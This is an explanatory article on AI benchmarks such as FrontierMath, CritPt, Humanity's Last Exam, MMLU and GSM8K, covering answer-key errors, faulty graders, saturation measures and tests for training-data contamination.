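FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, which released the first version in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take several days. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 problems that can take experts weeks, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*. After corrections in June 2026, Tiers 1 to 3 have 295 problems and Tier 4 has 43. Epoch has published only twelve of these, so a model is unlikely to have seen the others in its training data.

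The model can reason at length and run Python code, using up to a million tokens. It submits its answer as a short Python program that returns a number or another mathematical object, and software compares the result with the answer key.

A very easy problem in this format would be, "How many whole numbers from 1 to 10¹² are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5?" The answer, 266,666,666,666, is hard to guess, and a computer can check it instantly. But a solver could find it without a proof by noticing that 8 of the first 30 numbers qualify and assuming the pattern continues. Mathematicians usually have to prove their results, so a test that checks only the final answer leaves out an important part of their work.

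#### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch disclosed the funding in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Some mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was involved, and critics asked whether the company could have used the test to improve its score. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with contributors, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

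Epoch AI withholds some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI to check whether OpenAI's models score higher on the problems it has access to. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions it had, the model should have done better on the 28 than on the 20. The held-back problems may be easier, so the comparison cannot rule out a small benefit from access, but a large one is unlikely.

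#### Scores on Tier 4

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | First | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | First | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Corrected | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Corrected | 83.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Corrected | 87.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Corrected | 97.6 |

Epoch measured the first two scores, and OpenAI published the other four in September 2026. Two of the 43 problems in the corrected version of Tier 4 are public. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of the other 41, including those that Epoch had held back. Anthropic did not have the solutions, so access to them cannot explain Claude Fable 5.1's 87.8% either.

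The corrections account for some of the rise. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch fixed 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, so models could have been unfairly marked wrong on up to 19 of them. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems in the first version, which would be 52% of the 29 left after excluding those 19. Even on this generous calculation, models went from solving about half of the sound problems to nearly all of them in less than a year.

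With so little room left in Tier 4, Epoch has turned to problems that no mathematician has solved.

### CritPt

*CritPt*, short for "Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test", has 71 problems that each resemble a small research project (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025, *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*). More than 50 physicists wrote the problems based on their own research, and each problem took more than 40 hours of expert work on average. The physicists compare the problems to warm-up exercises that a supervisor might give a new graduate student.

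Some CritPt problems change a published result, so the solver has to work out a new one. Others require the solver to apply a known method to a new system or work out a difficult step that a published paper left out. Zhu and colleagues tested the problems on models to find loopholes and unclear wording, but avoided selecting problems based on whether a particular model failed them. CritPt's low early scores are therefore better evidence of what models could not do than HLE's.

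#### A problem on quantum errors

Zhu and colleagues published only one problem in full, with its solution. It concerns quantum computers, which store information in units called qubits. Operations on qubits often go wrong, so engineers spread the information over extra qubits so that they can detect many of the errors. In this problem, four physical qubits store two qubits' worth of information.

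Each operation on a pair of qubits goes wrong with probability p, in one of 15 equally likely ways. Models can attempt the whole problem at once or go through it in steps. The first step uses two operations and asks for the probability that the four qubits end up in the intended state. The operations act on separate pairs, and 3 of the 15 possible errors happen to leave a pair's state unchanged. Each pair therefore survives with probability 1 − 12p/15, and the answer is

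F = (1 − 12p/15)²

The next step allows the user to throw away every run in which the code detects an error. The probability that the stored information is correct is then

F = 1 − (16p²/75) / (1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75)

If p is 1%, the first formula gives 98.4% and the second gives 99.998%. Throwing away the faulty runs helps so much because a single faulty operation is either harmless or detectable, so undetected damage requires two faulty operations.

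The full problem involves five operations and a fifth qubit that helps detect errors. Its answer is a similar fraction, but with powers of p up to p⁵ and coefficients such as 32768/253125. A model could not plausibly guess this answer, and one mistake in the derivation would make the answer wrong.

To grade the answer, Zhu and colleagues let the model reason freely, then ask it to copy its result into a code template. An algebra program checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to the expert's. For numerical answers, the physicists set an acceptable margin of error, and when the answer is a program, software runs it on test cases. If a question has several parts, they must all be correct. The answers to the other 70 problems are private. Developers can submit solutions to an online server, but they must submit all 70 at once and can do so no more than ten times a day, which makes it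 hard to discover the answers by trial and error.

#### From 6% to 36%

GPT-5 had the best score at release, 5.7% over five runs. It reached 10.6% when it could run code and 12.6% when it could also search the web. No other model scored above 2%, and models without extended reasoning scored zero.

GPT-5 did somewhat better on the individual steps, scoring 15.3%. When it received the correct answer to each earlier step, its score rose to 20.0%. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps therefore explain only a small part of its failures, and most steps were too hard for it even with the earlier answers supplied.

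By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on the same problems, 35.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. It worked without tools, as GPT-5 did when it scored 5.7%. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* describes how software that organises a model's work raised the score of Kimi K2.6, an open model, from 8% to 21.4%.

Zhu's team has since released a revised version, CritPt v2, on which models can run code but can't access the internet. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports that when v2 came out, seven frontier models had each already solved the same 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, so each must have scored at least 43%. Artificial Analysis now uses only the other 40 problems in its overall index of model ability, which is another case of adversarial filtering, this time applied after the test was complete.

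### What people expected

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would score above 50% on HLE by the end of 2025, when the best score was still 13%. Whether they were right depends on the test conditions. AI Stats lists 50.7% for xAI's Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, without saying whether the model used tools, and 50% for GPT-5.2 Pro that December, with web search and code. Live Science gives 48.4% as the highest score by 12 February 2026. All these scores are close to the forecast, which was much more accurate than most early forecasts for MATH and MMLU.

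The same researchers were less cautious when they called HLE "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The *Nature* version of January 2026 calls it simply an expert-level benchmark. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* listed HLE as a legacy test and used HLE-Diamond, a corrected set of 1,000 questions, instead.

In 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest FrontierMath problems and expected AI to need at least several years to solve them. Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of Tier 4, an even harder set of problems that Epoch had added to the benchmark.

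Zhu and colleagues thought CritPt could remain difficult for new generations of models "for a substantial amount of time", because GPT-5, released near the end of their work, did only slightly better than o3. Comparing two models gave them too little evidence for a trend. The best score without tools rose sixfold in a little over a year, although models still failed most of the original problems.

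Some tests outlasted others that people find harder. GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of a set of mathematics problems that can take experts weeks, while the best models still missed at least 30% of HLE, which includes questions that the right specialist could answer from memory. Errors in HLE's answer key are part of the reason. Another is probably that some of its questions depend on facts that a model can't work out through reasoning and computation, as it can the answer to a mathematics problem. One example is how many tendons are attached to a bone in a hummingbird's tail.

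## How many of the questions are themselves wrong?

The people who write answer keys sometimes make mistakes, as they did on BoolQ and GSM8K. Such errors matter much more when the best models miss only a few questions on a test than when they miss half.

Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, and a model never gives those wrong answers. If the model gets 60% of the other questions right, it scores 57%, and errors in the key account for 5 of the 43 points it loses. If it gets 98% of them right, it scores 93.1%, and errors in the key account for 5 of the 6.9 points it loses. A later model that makes half as many real mistakes would score 94.1%, about one point higher. On a test of 198 questions, that gain would be too small to distinguish from chance.

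Fewer people can check the answers to harder questions. Anyone who can add and multiply can check a GSM8K answer, but a FrontierMath problem can take a specialist days. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

### How filtering concentrates errors

Adversarial filtering makes the problem worse, because faulty questions pass the filter more easily than sound ones. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong answer keys, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones.

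- Wrong keys: 50 questions. The models' answers never match the key, so all 50 stay in.
- Sound questions: 950. The models fail 20% of them, so 190 stay in.
- Share of wrong keys in the final set: 50 / (50 + 190) ≈ 21%

In general, if w is the share of submitted questions with wrong keys and a is the models' accuracy on the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

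Filtering out questions that models can answer leaves a larger share of questions with wrong answer keys when the models are better. If 5% of the keys are wrong before filtering, the share afterward is 6% when the models can answer 20% of the sound questions, and 51% when they can answer 95%.

The calculation assumes that models always fail a question whose answer key is wrong. In practice they sometimes choose the same wrong answer as the key. If they did so a quarter of the time, the share in the first example would be about 16% instead of 21%.

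Results on medical exam questions fit this pattern. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged 612 answer keys without seeing how other models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then examined each objection. Twelve models had all missed 107 of the questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. The objection survived this review for 59 of those 94 (63%), compared with at most 6 of 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly. No doctor had yet checked the objections, and the auditing model may make the same mistakes as the models that took the test, but the difference is very large.

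### MMLU

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts traced questions to their original sources where possible. They looked for unclear questions, unclear options, questions with no correct option or more than one, and answer keys that named the wrong option.

Gema and colleagues found faults in more than 9% of the MMLU questions they checked. After adjusting for subject size, they estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Virology was the worst subject: 57% of its questions had errors, and 33% had the wrong answer marked as correct. In one of them, the answer marked as correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

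Many of the errors were unrelated to difficulty. In college chemistry, software that copied questions from their source sometimes turned the second line of a question into option A and dropped option D. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere in the test. In formal logic, one answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although both mean "F and L and not C".

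Removing the faulty questions sharply raised scores in the worst-affected subjects. In virology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 60% to 91%. Gema and colleagues stress that rankings also changed, with Llama 3.1 405B rising from 16th to joint first in virology. That is weak evidence, because only 43 sound virology questions remained, and the gap between the models tied for first (93%) and those in fifth (91%) was one question. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Removing questions cannot add to the 9 in 100 that GPT-4 had missed, so something else must have differed between the two sets of results.

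In 2024, Gema and colleagues found that models could not yet reliably detect the errors. Newer models are much more useful for this. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes work by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who gave 5,406 questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They examined 69 on which the models' shared answer conflicted with the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the models' answer was right on 61. This method misses unclear questions on which models disagree and wrong keys that models happen to match.

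### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond probably has a lower error rate, because its creators selected questions on which experts agreed with the answer key. GPT-6 Astra has the top score that Artificial Analysis lists, and it missed only about seven questions. A strong model should usually disagree with a wrong answer, so the key is unlikely to contain many more than seven errors. This reasoning would fail if the model had memorised the key from its training data.

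The full set of 448 questions is less reliable. In a blog post, an alignment research group at NYU proposed the rate of expert agreement, 74%, as an estimate of the highest meaningful score. It argued that the remaining questions probably contained mistakes, so a model that scored above 74% might partly be learning to reproduce them. The estimate is cautious, since two specialists can disagree about a sound question.

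*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* ranks 19,164 questions from many tests by how suspicious the pattern of models' answers is. It flagged six GPQA questions. These were 0.7% of all flagged questions, and GPQA made up 0.9% of the collection, so its questions were flagged no more often than average. The researchers could not tell whether the six answer keys were wrong or the strongest models had all been misled in the same way. They treated every GPQA key as correct, because people outside the field cannot reliably judge them.

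### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's organisers paid the public to report errors until March 2025. Phan and colleagues say the organisers removed all the correctly reported errors, along with questions that were easy to answer by searching the web. Models scored about the same on the cleaned version as on the original.

That July, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used independent experts and an agent that searches scientific papers. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29% and reports that FutureHouse released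 a smaller, vetted set of questions. Ríos blames the high error rate on the adversarial filtering.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own reviews, in which experts disagreed with the published answer on 15.4% of the public questions and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. Neither group was disinterested, since FutureHouse had a commercial reason to promote its agent and the organisers had a reputation to protect. Even the lower estimate is more than twice the error rate for MMLU.

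In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, while frontier models tried to solve the question eight times. Alibaba's experts then made the final decision. If a question was faulty but repairable, two outside teams each proposed a correction, and Alibaba's experts chose one or combined them.

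Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 questions as they were, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. These numbers make HLE look worse than it is, because many repairs changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores. The score changes below imply that the repairs changed the answer or wording of about 26% of the text-only questions, and some of the wording changes only fixed formatting.

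One repair concerns a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes tokens, and the main model accepts each one with probability

min(1, P_main / P_draft)

where P_main and P_draft are the probabilities that the two models give to the token. The question asks what share of tokens to expect the main model to accept if the same model does both jobs. The ratio is then always 1, so it should accept every token. The original key gave a share below 1, because graphics chips round the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1. An engineer might defend the original as a description of real hardware, so the fault may lie in the question's wording rather than in the answer.

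The table compares scores on the text-only questions before and after the repairs.

| Model | All questions, original (%) | All questions, repaired (%) | Repaired questions only, original (%) | Repaired questions only, repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
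| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The models had often been right when the old key marked them wrong. The repairs broke one tie and otherwise left the models in the same order, but some gaps changed. GPT-5.2 went from 7.1 points behind first place to 4.9. Its calibration error on the repaired questions also fell from 63 to 28 points, so it had looked overconfident partly because the old key rejected correct answers.

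Models helped suggest the repairs, which could have biased the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving every decision to experts and not treating agreement among models as proof. Alibaba's own model gained 8.2 points, no more than its competitors, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI had mathematicians review FrontierMath's problems before using them, and its early estimates were that about 7% to 10% had errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch announced this in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* and said it believed most of the flags were valid. People then checked the problems.

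On 12 June Epoch AI released version 2, which corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the test. The rate was 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% for Tier 4. The earlier estimates were at least four times too low, even though specialists had written and reviewed the problems. Finding a subtle mistake in a research-level solution can take as long as solving the problem, and few reviewers can spend days on each one. A model can attempt hundreds of problems, and people can then check those where its answer differs from the key.

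The errors had also distorted earlier judgements of what models could do. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published before the review, Epoch AI pooled the results of many runs by many models. It found that 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one run, and guessed that unlimited further runs would not raise the total above 70%. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, the highest possible score was about 67%, and the models together had solved about 57/67, or 85%, of the sound problems. The apparent limit on the models' abilities may therefore have been largely due to errors in the test.

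Errors of this kind change models' scores more than their ranking. If a third of the answer keys are wrong, two models that solve 60% and 75% of the sound problems score 40% and 50%. The better model still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 15 points to 10. The ranking can change when two models are close, or when one is better at the kinds of problems that have more errors.

### When the grader is wrong

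A model can also lose credit when both the question and the answer key are right. Many tests with free-form answers use a second language model as a grader, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it is written in an unfamiliar form.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, looked for faulty questions in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. After a mathematician reviewed the whole set twice, the team edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that a grader could not mark fairly, including 115 that require a proof and 61 that came with an image in the original competition. One requires the perimeter of "the figure shown", but no figure is attached. GPT-5 responded with a request for the missing figure, and the grader marked that response wrong.

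Ballon and colleagues then had five models solve the other 4,181 problems and graded the same answers twice, once with Omni-Judge, the grader released with the test, and once with OpenAI's newer GPT-5 mini. Switching to GPT-5 mini put Gemini 3 Pro in first place. On the hardest problems, the choice of grader changed one model's score by 12 points.

The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. In 14 they found a fault in the problem or its key. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to see that two expressions were equal. The key to one problem is a sum:

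min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + min(n − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2n − 1)

GPT-5 gave the shorter answer n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 ≈ 6.7 also rounds up to 7. The mathematicians proved that the two formulas agree for every n, but Omni-Judge marked the answer wrong because it looked different.

Even a better grader can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key is wrong. Another question asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs but omits (9, 2), which works because 9² + 2² = 85 is divisible by 9 × 2 − 1 = 17. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, but GPT-5 mini, which had been instructed to trust the key, marked it wrong. Omni-Judge happened to accept it.

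Faulty grading can also make scores too high on tests of software work. In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs a fault in a real program, and the grader runs software tests on the result. If a function should handle negative numbers but the tests use only positive ones, a repair that fails on negative numbers will pass. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a July 2025 paper that found too few test cases in SWE-bench Verified. The paper also reports that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. Such faults are harder to notice than wrong answer keys because developers have little reason to complain about errors that raise their scores.

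### What correction can restore

One round of corrections rarely removes every invalid question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) rechecked GSM8K and another test that an earlier team had cleaned. Models that do well on most questions should also tend to do well on any sound question, so the researchers looked for questions that broke this pattern and gave them to an expert, who found 16 more that were invalid.

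Each corrected version of HLE has a different drawback. HLE-Verified keeps all 2,500 questions but labels 689 as uncertain, so scores depend on whether an evaluator includes them. HLE-Rolling, which Phan and colleagues launched after the audits, receives regular corrections and new questions, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same release. HLE-Diamond, the set that Artificial Analysis now uses, has only 1,000 questions, which raises the standard error for a model that scores 50% to 1.6 points, from 1.0 on the original 2,500. This small loss of precision is worth accepting to remove errors that may affect 15% to 26% of the questions.

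The corrections to MMLU came too late to make it useful for comparing the best models, which already score close to the ceiling implied by a 6.5% error rate. Three months after Epoch corrected FrontierMath's Tier 4, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of it, so that test was also useful for only a short time after its correction. The corrections made OpenAI's result believable, because a model could have scored so high on the first version only by reproducing its mistakes.

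HLE would benefit more from correction. If 15% to 26% of its questions are faulty, a perfect model might score only 74% to 85% on the original test, so the 70% Moonshot reports for Kimi K3.1 Pro may leave 4 to 15 points for improvement rather than 30. With a corrected version, evaluators could tell whether the best models still fail many of the sound questions or already answer nearly all of them correctly.

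## Why do benchmarks saturate?

When the best models all get about the same high score on a test, the simplest explanation is that they have learned to do what it asks. But they may also have seen the questions, or close variants, during training. Developers may have trained them on so many similar questions that they are unusually good at that kind of test. Or the models may still differ in ability, and the test has too few questions to show it. All of these can be partly true of the same test, and wrong answer keys can add to the problem by lowering the ceiling. But each explanation makes a different prediction:

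| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Real gains in ability | Scores stay high on new questions of the same difficulty |
| Leaked questions | Scores fall on new questions, even of the same kind |
| Training for the test's format | A model's lead shrinks when its rivals get the same training |
| Too few questions | A larger test of the same kind separates the models |

### An index of saturation

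To compare many tests, Akhtar and colleagues expressed saturation as a number. They take the best score on a test, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap between them by its standard error:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the top five models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

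In the usual formula, m is n, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want test size to dominate the results.

Suppose the best score on GPQA Diamond is 96.3% and the fifth best is 94.5%. With 198 questions, the calculation is:

- s₁(1 − s₁) = 0.963 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0356
- s₅(1 − s₅) = 0.945 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0520
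- m = √198 ≈ 14.1
- SE = √(0.0876 / 14.1) ≈ 0.079
- R = 0.018 / 0.079 ≈ 0.23
- Index = exp(−0.23²) ≈ 0.95

If m is the full 198, the standard error drops to 0.021, R rises to 0.86 and the index falls to 0.48. The test's saturation then changes from "very high" to "moderate" for the same five models.

For GPQA Diamond, this difference has little practical importance. A gap is significant at the usual 95% level only if R is above 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. Both versions therefore imply that the test cannot reliably separate first place from fifth. They also agree on the direction of change. In Akhtar and colleagues' own data, which go up to late 2025, the best score was 87.7% and the fifth 82.9%. These give an index of 0.88 by the default method and 0.16 with the full test size, so the top of the table has since become more crowded on either measure. (Their entry lists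 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, but these figures use the correct 198.)

On larger tests, the choice can reverse the conclusion. The table below gives five of their examples, with the index recalculated for the full number of questions. LiveBench is a mixed test with regularly replaced questions, LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a misconception.

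| Test | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index, default | Index, full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

By default, LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated. But with all its questions counted, the gap between first and fifth place is almost three standard errors, which is clear evidence of a difference. The order of the five tests stays the same. Akhtar and colleagues found this pattern across their whole collection. Using the full test size barely changed the tests' saturation ranking (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 tests (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for ranking tests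 than for counting how many are saturated.

There is some reason to use a larger error than the full test size implies, because leaderboards often combine scores from evaluators who used different prompts and settings. But nothing suggests that this noise depends on the square root of a test's size. The default is a compromise and does not estimate the real uncertainty.

The index also does not measure how close scores are to the ceiling, which is half of what people usually mean by saturation. LiveBench has one of the highest indexes in the study, even though its top five models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

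### Sixty benchmarks and six hypotheses

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks, including BoolQ, MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and presented the results at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They took the benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers had published on their models since 2022, from widely cited papers and from targeted searches. By their default index, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

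The researchers then tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last:

| Hypothesis | Tests compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English, 16 multilingual | English tests were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
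| Tests written by people last longer than machine-generated ones | All 60, by method | Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age; machine-generated tests were too new to judge |
| Multiple-choice and similar tests saturate faster than tests with free-form answers | 28 fixed-answer, 31 free-form | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | All 60 | Older tests were somewhat more saturated; use had no clear effect once age was taken into account |
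| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 with templates, 46 without | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

In an analysis of all the properties together, a test's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, though both results need careful interpretation.

The raw trend between a benchmark's age and its saturation is weak. Saturation was high or very high for 42.9% of the tests less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against treating this trend as a law of benchmark ageing. They also leave open whether benchmarks are becoming useless faster than they used to, because nobody has tracked enough dated scores under a fixed definition.

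A test's age could affect saturation for several reasons. Akhtar and colleagues think that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test, but they acknowledge that they cannot show this from their data. Models have also improved in general since the older tests came out, and the writers of those tests designed them for much weaker models. Either would make an old test look more saturated, even if no developer had ever optimised for it.

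The effect of size is partly built into the index. For given scores, R grows with the fourth root of the number of questions, so a test with 16 times as many questions has twice the R. If the smaller test has an index of 0.8, the larger one has 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. Larger tests would therefore look less saturated even if the gaps between models were identical. Adding questions does help test designers detect smaller differences, but the effect of size doesn't explain why the models' scores came so close together.

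### Private and refreshed questions

If leaked questions were the main cause of saturation, tests with secret questions should last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign of this, but four private tests are too few to settle the matter. Suppose none of the four had been highly saturated, the best possible result for secrecy. The chance of picking four such tests at random from the 60 is

(31/60) × (30/59) × (29/58) × (28/57) ≈ 6%

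Even a perfect record would have just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. The study therefore does not support the idea that secrecy keeps a test useful for longer, but it is not good evidence against that idea either.

Private or new questions can stop a model from recalling answers, but a benchmark can still saturate as models get better at skills such as mathematics. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is almost entirely private, and GPT-6 Astra still solved nearly all of it. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench use recent questions to limit leakage, yet the top models on LiveBench are within about a point of one another.

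Both methods also have drawbacks. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes, and that replacing questions makes it harder to compare scores from year to year. They suggest combining a fixed set of questions, which keeps scores comparable, with hidden ones that change regularly.

### An 80% threshold

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a much simpler definition of saturation, counting a benchmark as surpassed if any model had scored at least 80%. They applied it to the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks.

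By this measure, models had surpassed 27 of the benchmarks and not the other 25. Of those 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. The only two older ones, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, test video understanding. Deveci and Ataman also noticed that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it, so the latest announcements mostly include benchmarks that are still hard for models.

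The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures something different from the saturation index. The top models on LiveBench are almost tied, yet at about 79% they would fall just short of the threshold. Scores on GPQA Diamond passed it in late 2024, but the benchmark still distinguished between models for some time afterwards. The threshold also ignores the score a model would get by guessing.

Deveci and Ataman doubt that surpassing a benchmark shows that a model can reason. Models often do well on the existing tests of a skill and then score much lower on a new, harder one. Deveci and Ataman suspect that what looks like reasoning may depend on how a test is designed and what the model was trained on.

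However, a lower score on a harder test is weak evidence that leakage inflated the earlier scores, because the extra difficulty could also explain the drop, as Deveci and Ataman accept. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to search the training data for the test questions or write new questions that are no harder than the old ones.

### The search of GPT-3's training data

OpenAI made one of the first large searches for test questions in a model's training data for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove these questions, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They therefore looked for every test item that shared a run of words, usually 13 words long, with the training data, and checked whether GPT-3 did worse on the remaining "clean" items.

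On a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half of the items. Yet GPT-3 usually scored almost the same on the clean items as on the whole test. Many of the matches were harmless. In three reading tests, the search flagged over 90% of the items, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained only the passage, not the question and its answer.

Two tests looked more suspicious. The search flagged 45% of the pronoun puzzles in the Winograd Schema Challenge, and GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the clean ones. The researchers confirmed that 132 of the puzzles were in the training data, though in a different format. On PIQA, the test of everyday physics, the search flagged 29% of the questions, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise text, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions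 may simply have been easier.

This is fairly good evidence that leakage had little effect on GPT-3's overall scores. But such a search can miss paraphrased questions, and it requires access to the training data, which most developers keep secret. Other methods rely on indirect signs, such as a model assigning unusually high probability to the exact wording of a question. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that a result of "no contamination detected" by one method does not show that the training data were clean.

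### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Writing new questions avoids the need to see the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the set of school word problems. At Scale AI, they had people write a new set of 1,205 problems called GSM1k, without any help from language models. One problem says that Lee bought 6 shares of Delta stock at $40 each and asks what the price per share should be when he sells if he wants to make $24. (He needs $4 more per share, so the answer is $44.)

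The comparison is only fair if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and discarded any problem that a second person solved differently. They then made several checks:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K or 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.
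- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models too old to have learned from GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did better.

Even the models whose scores dropped a lot had learned to solve problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

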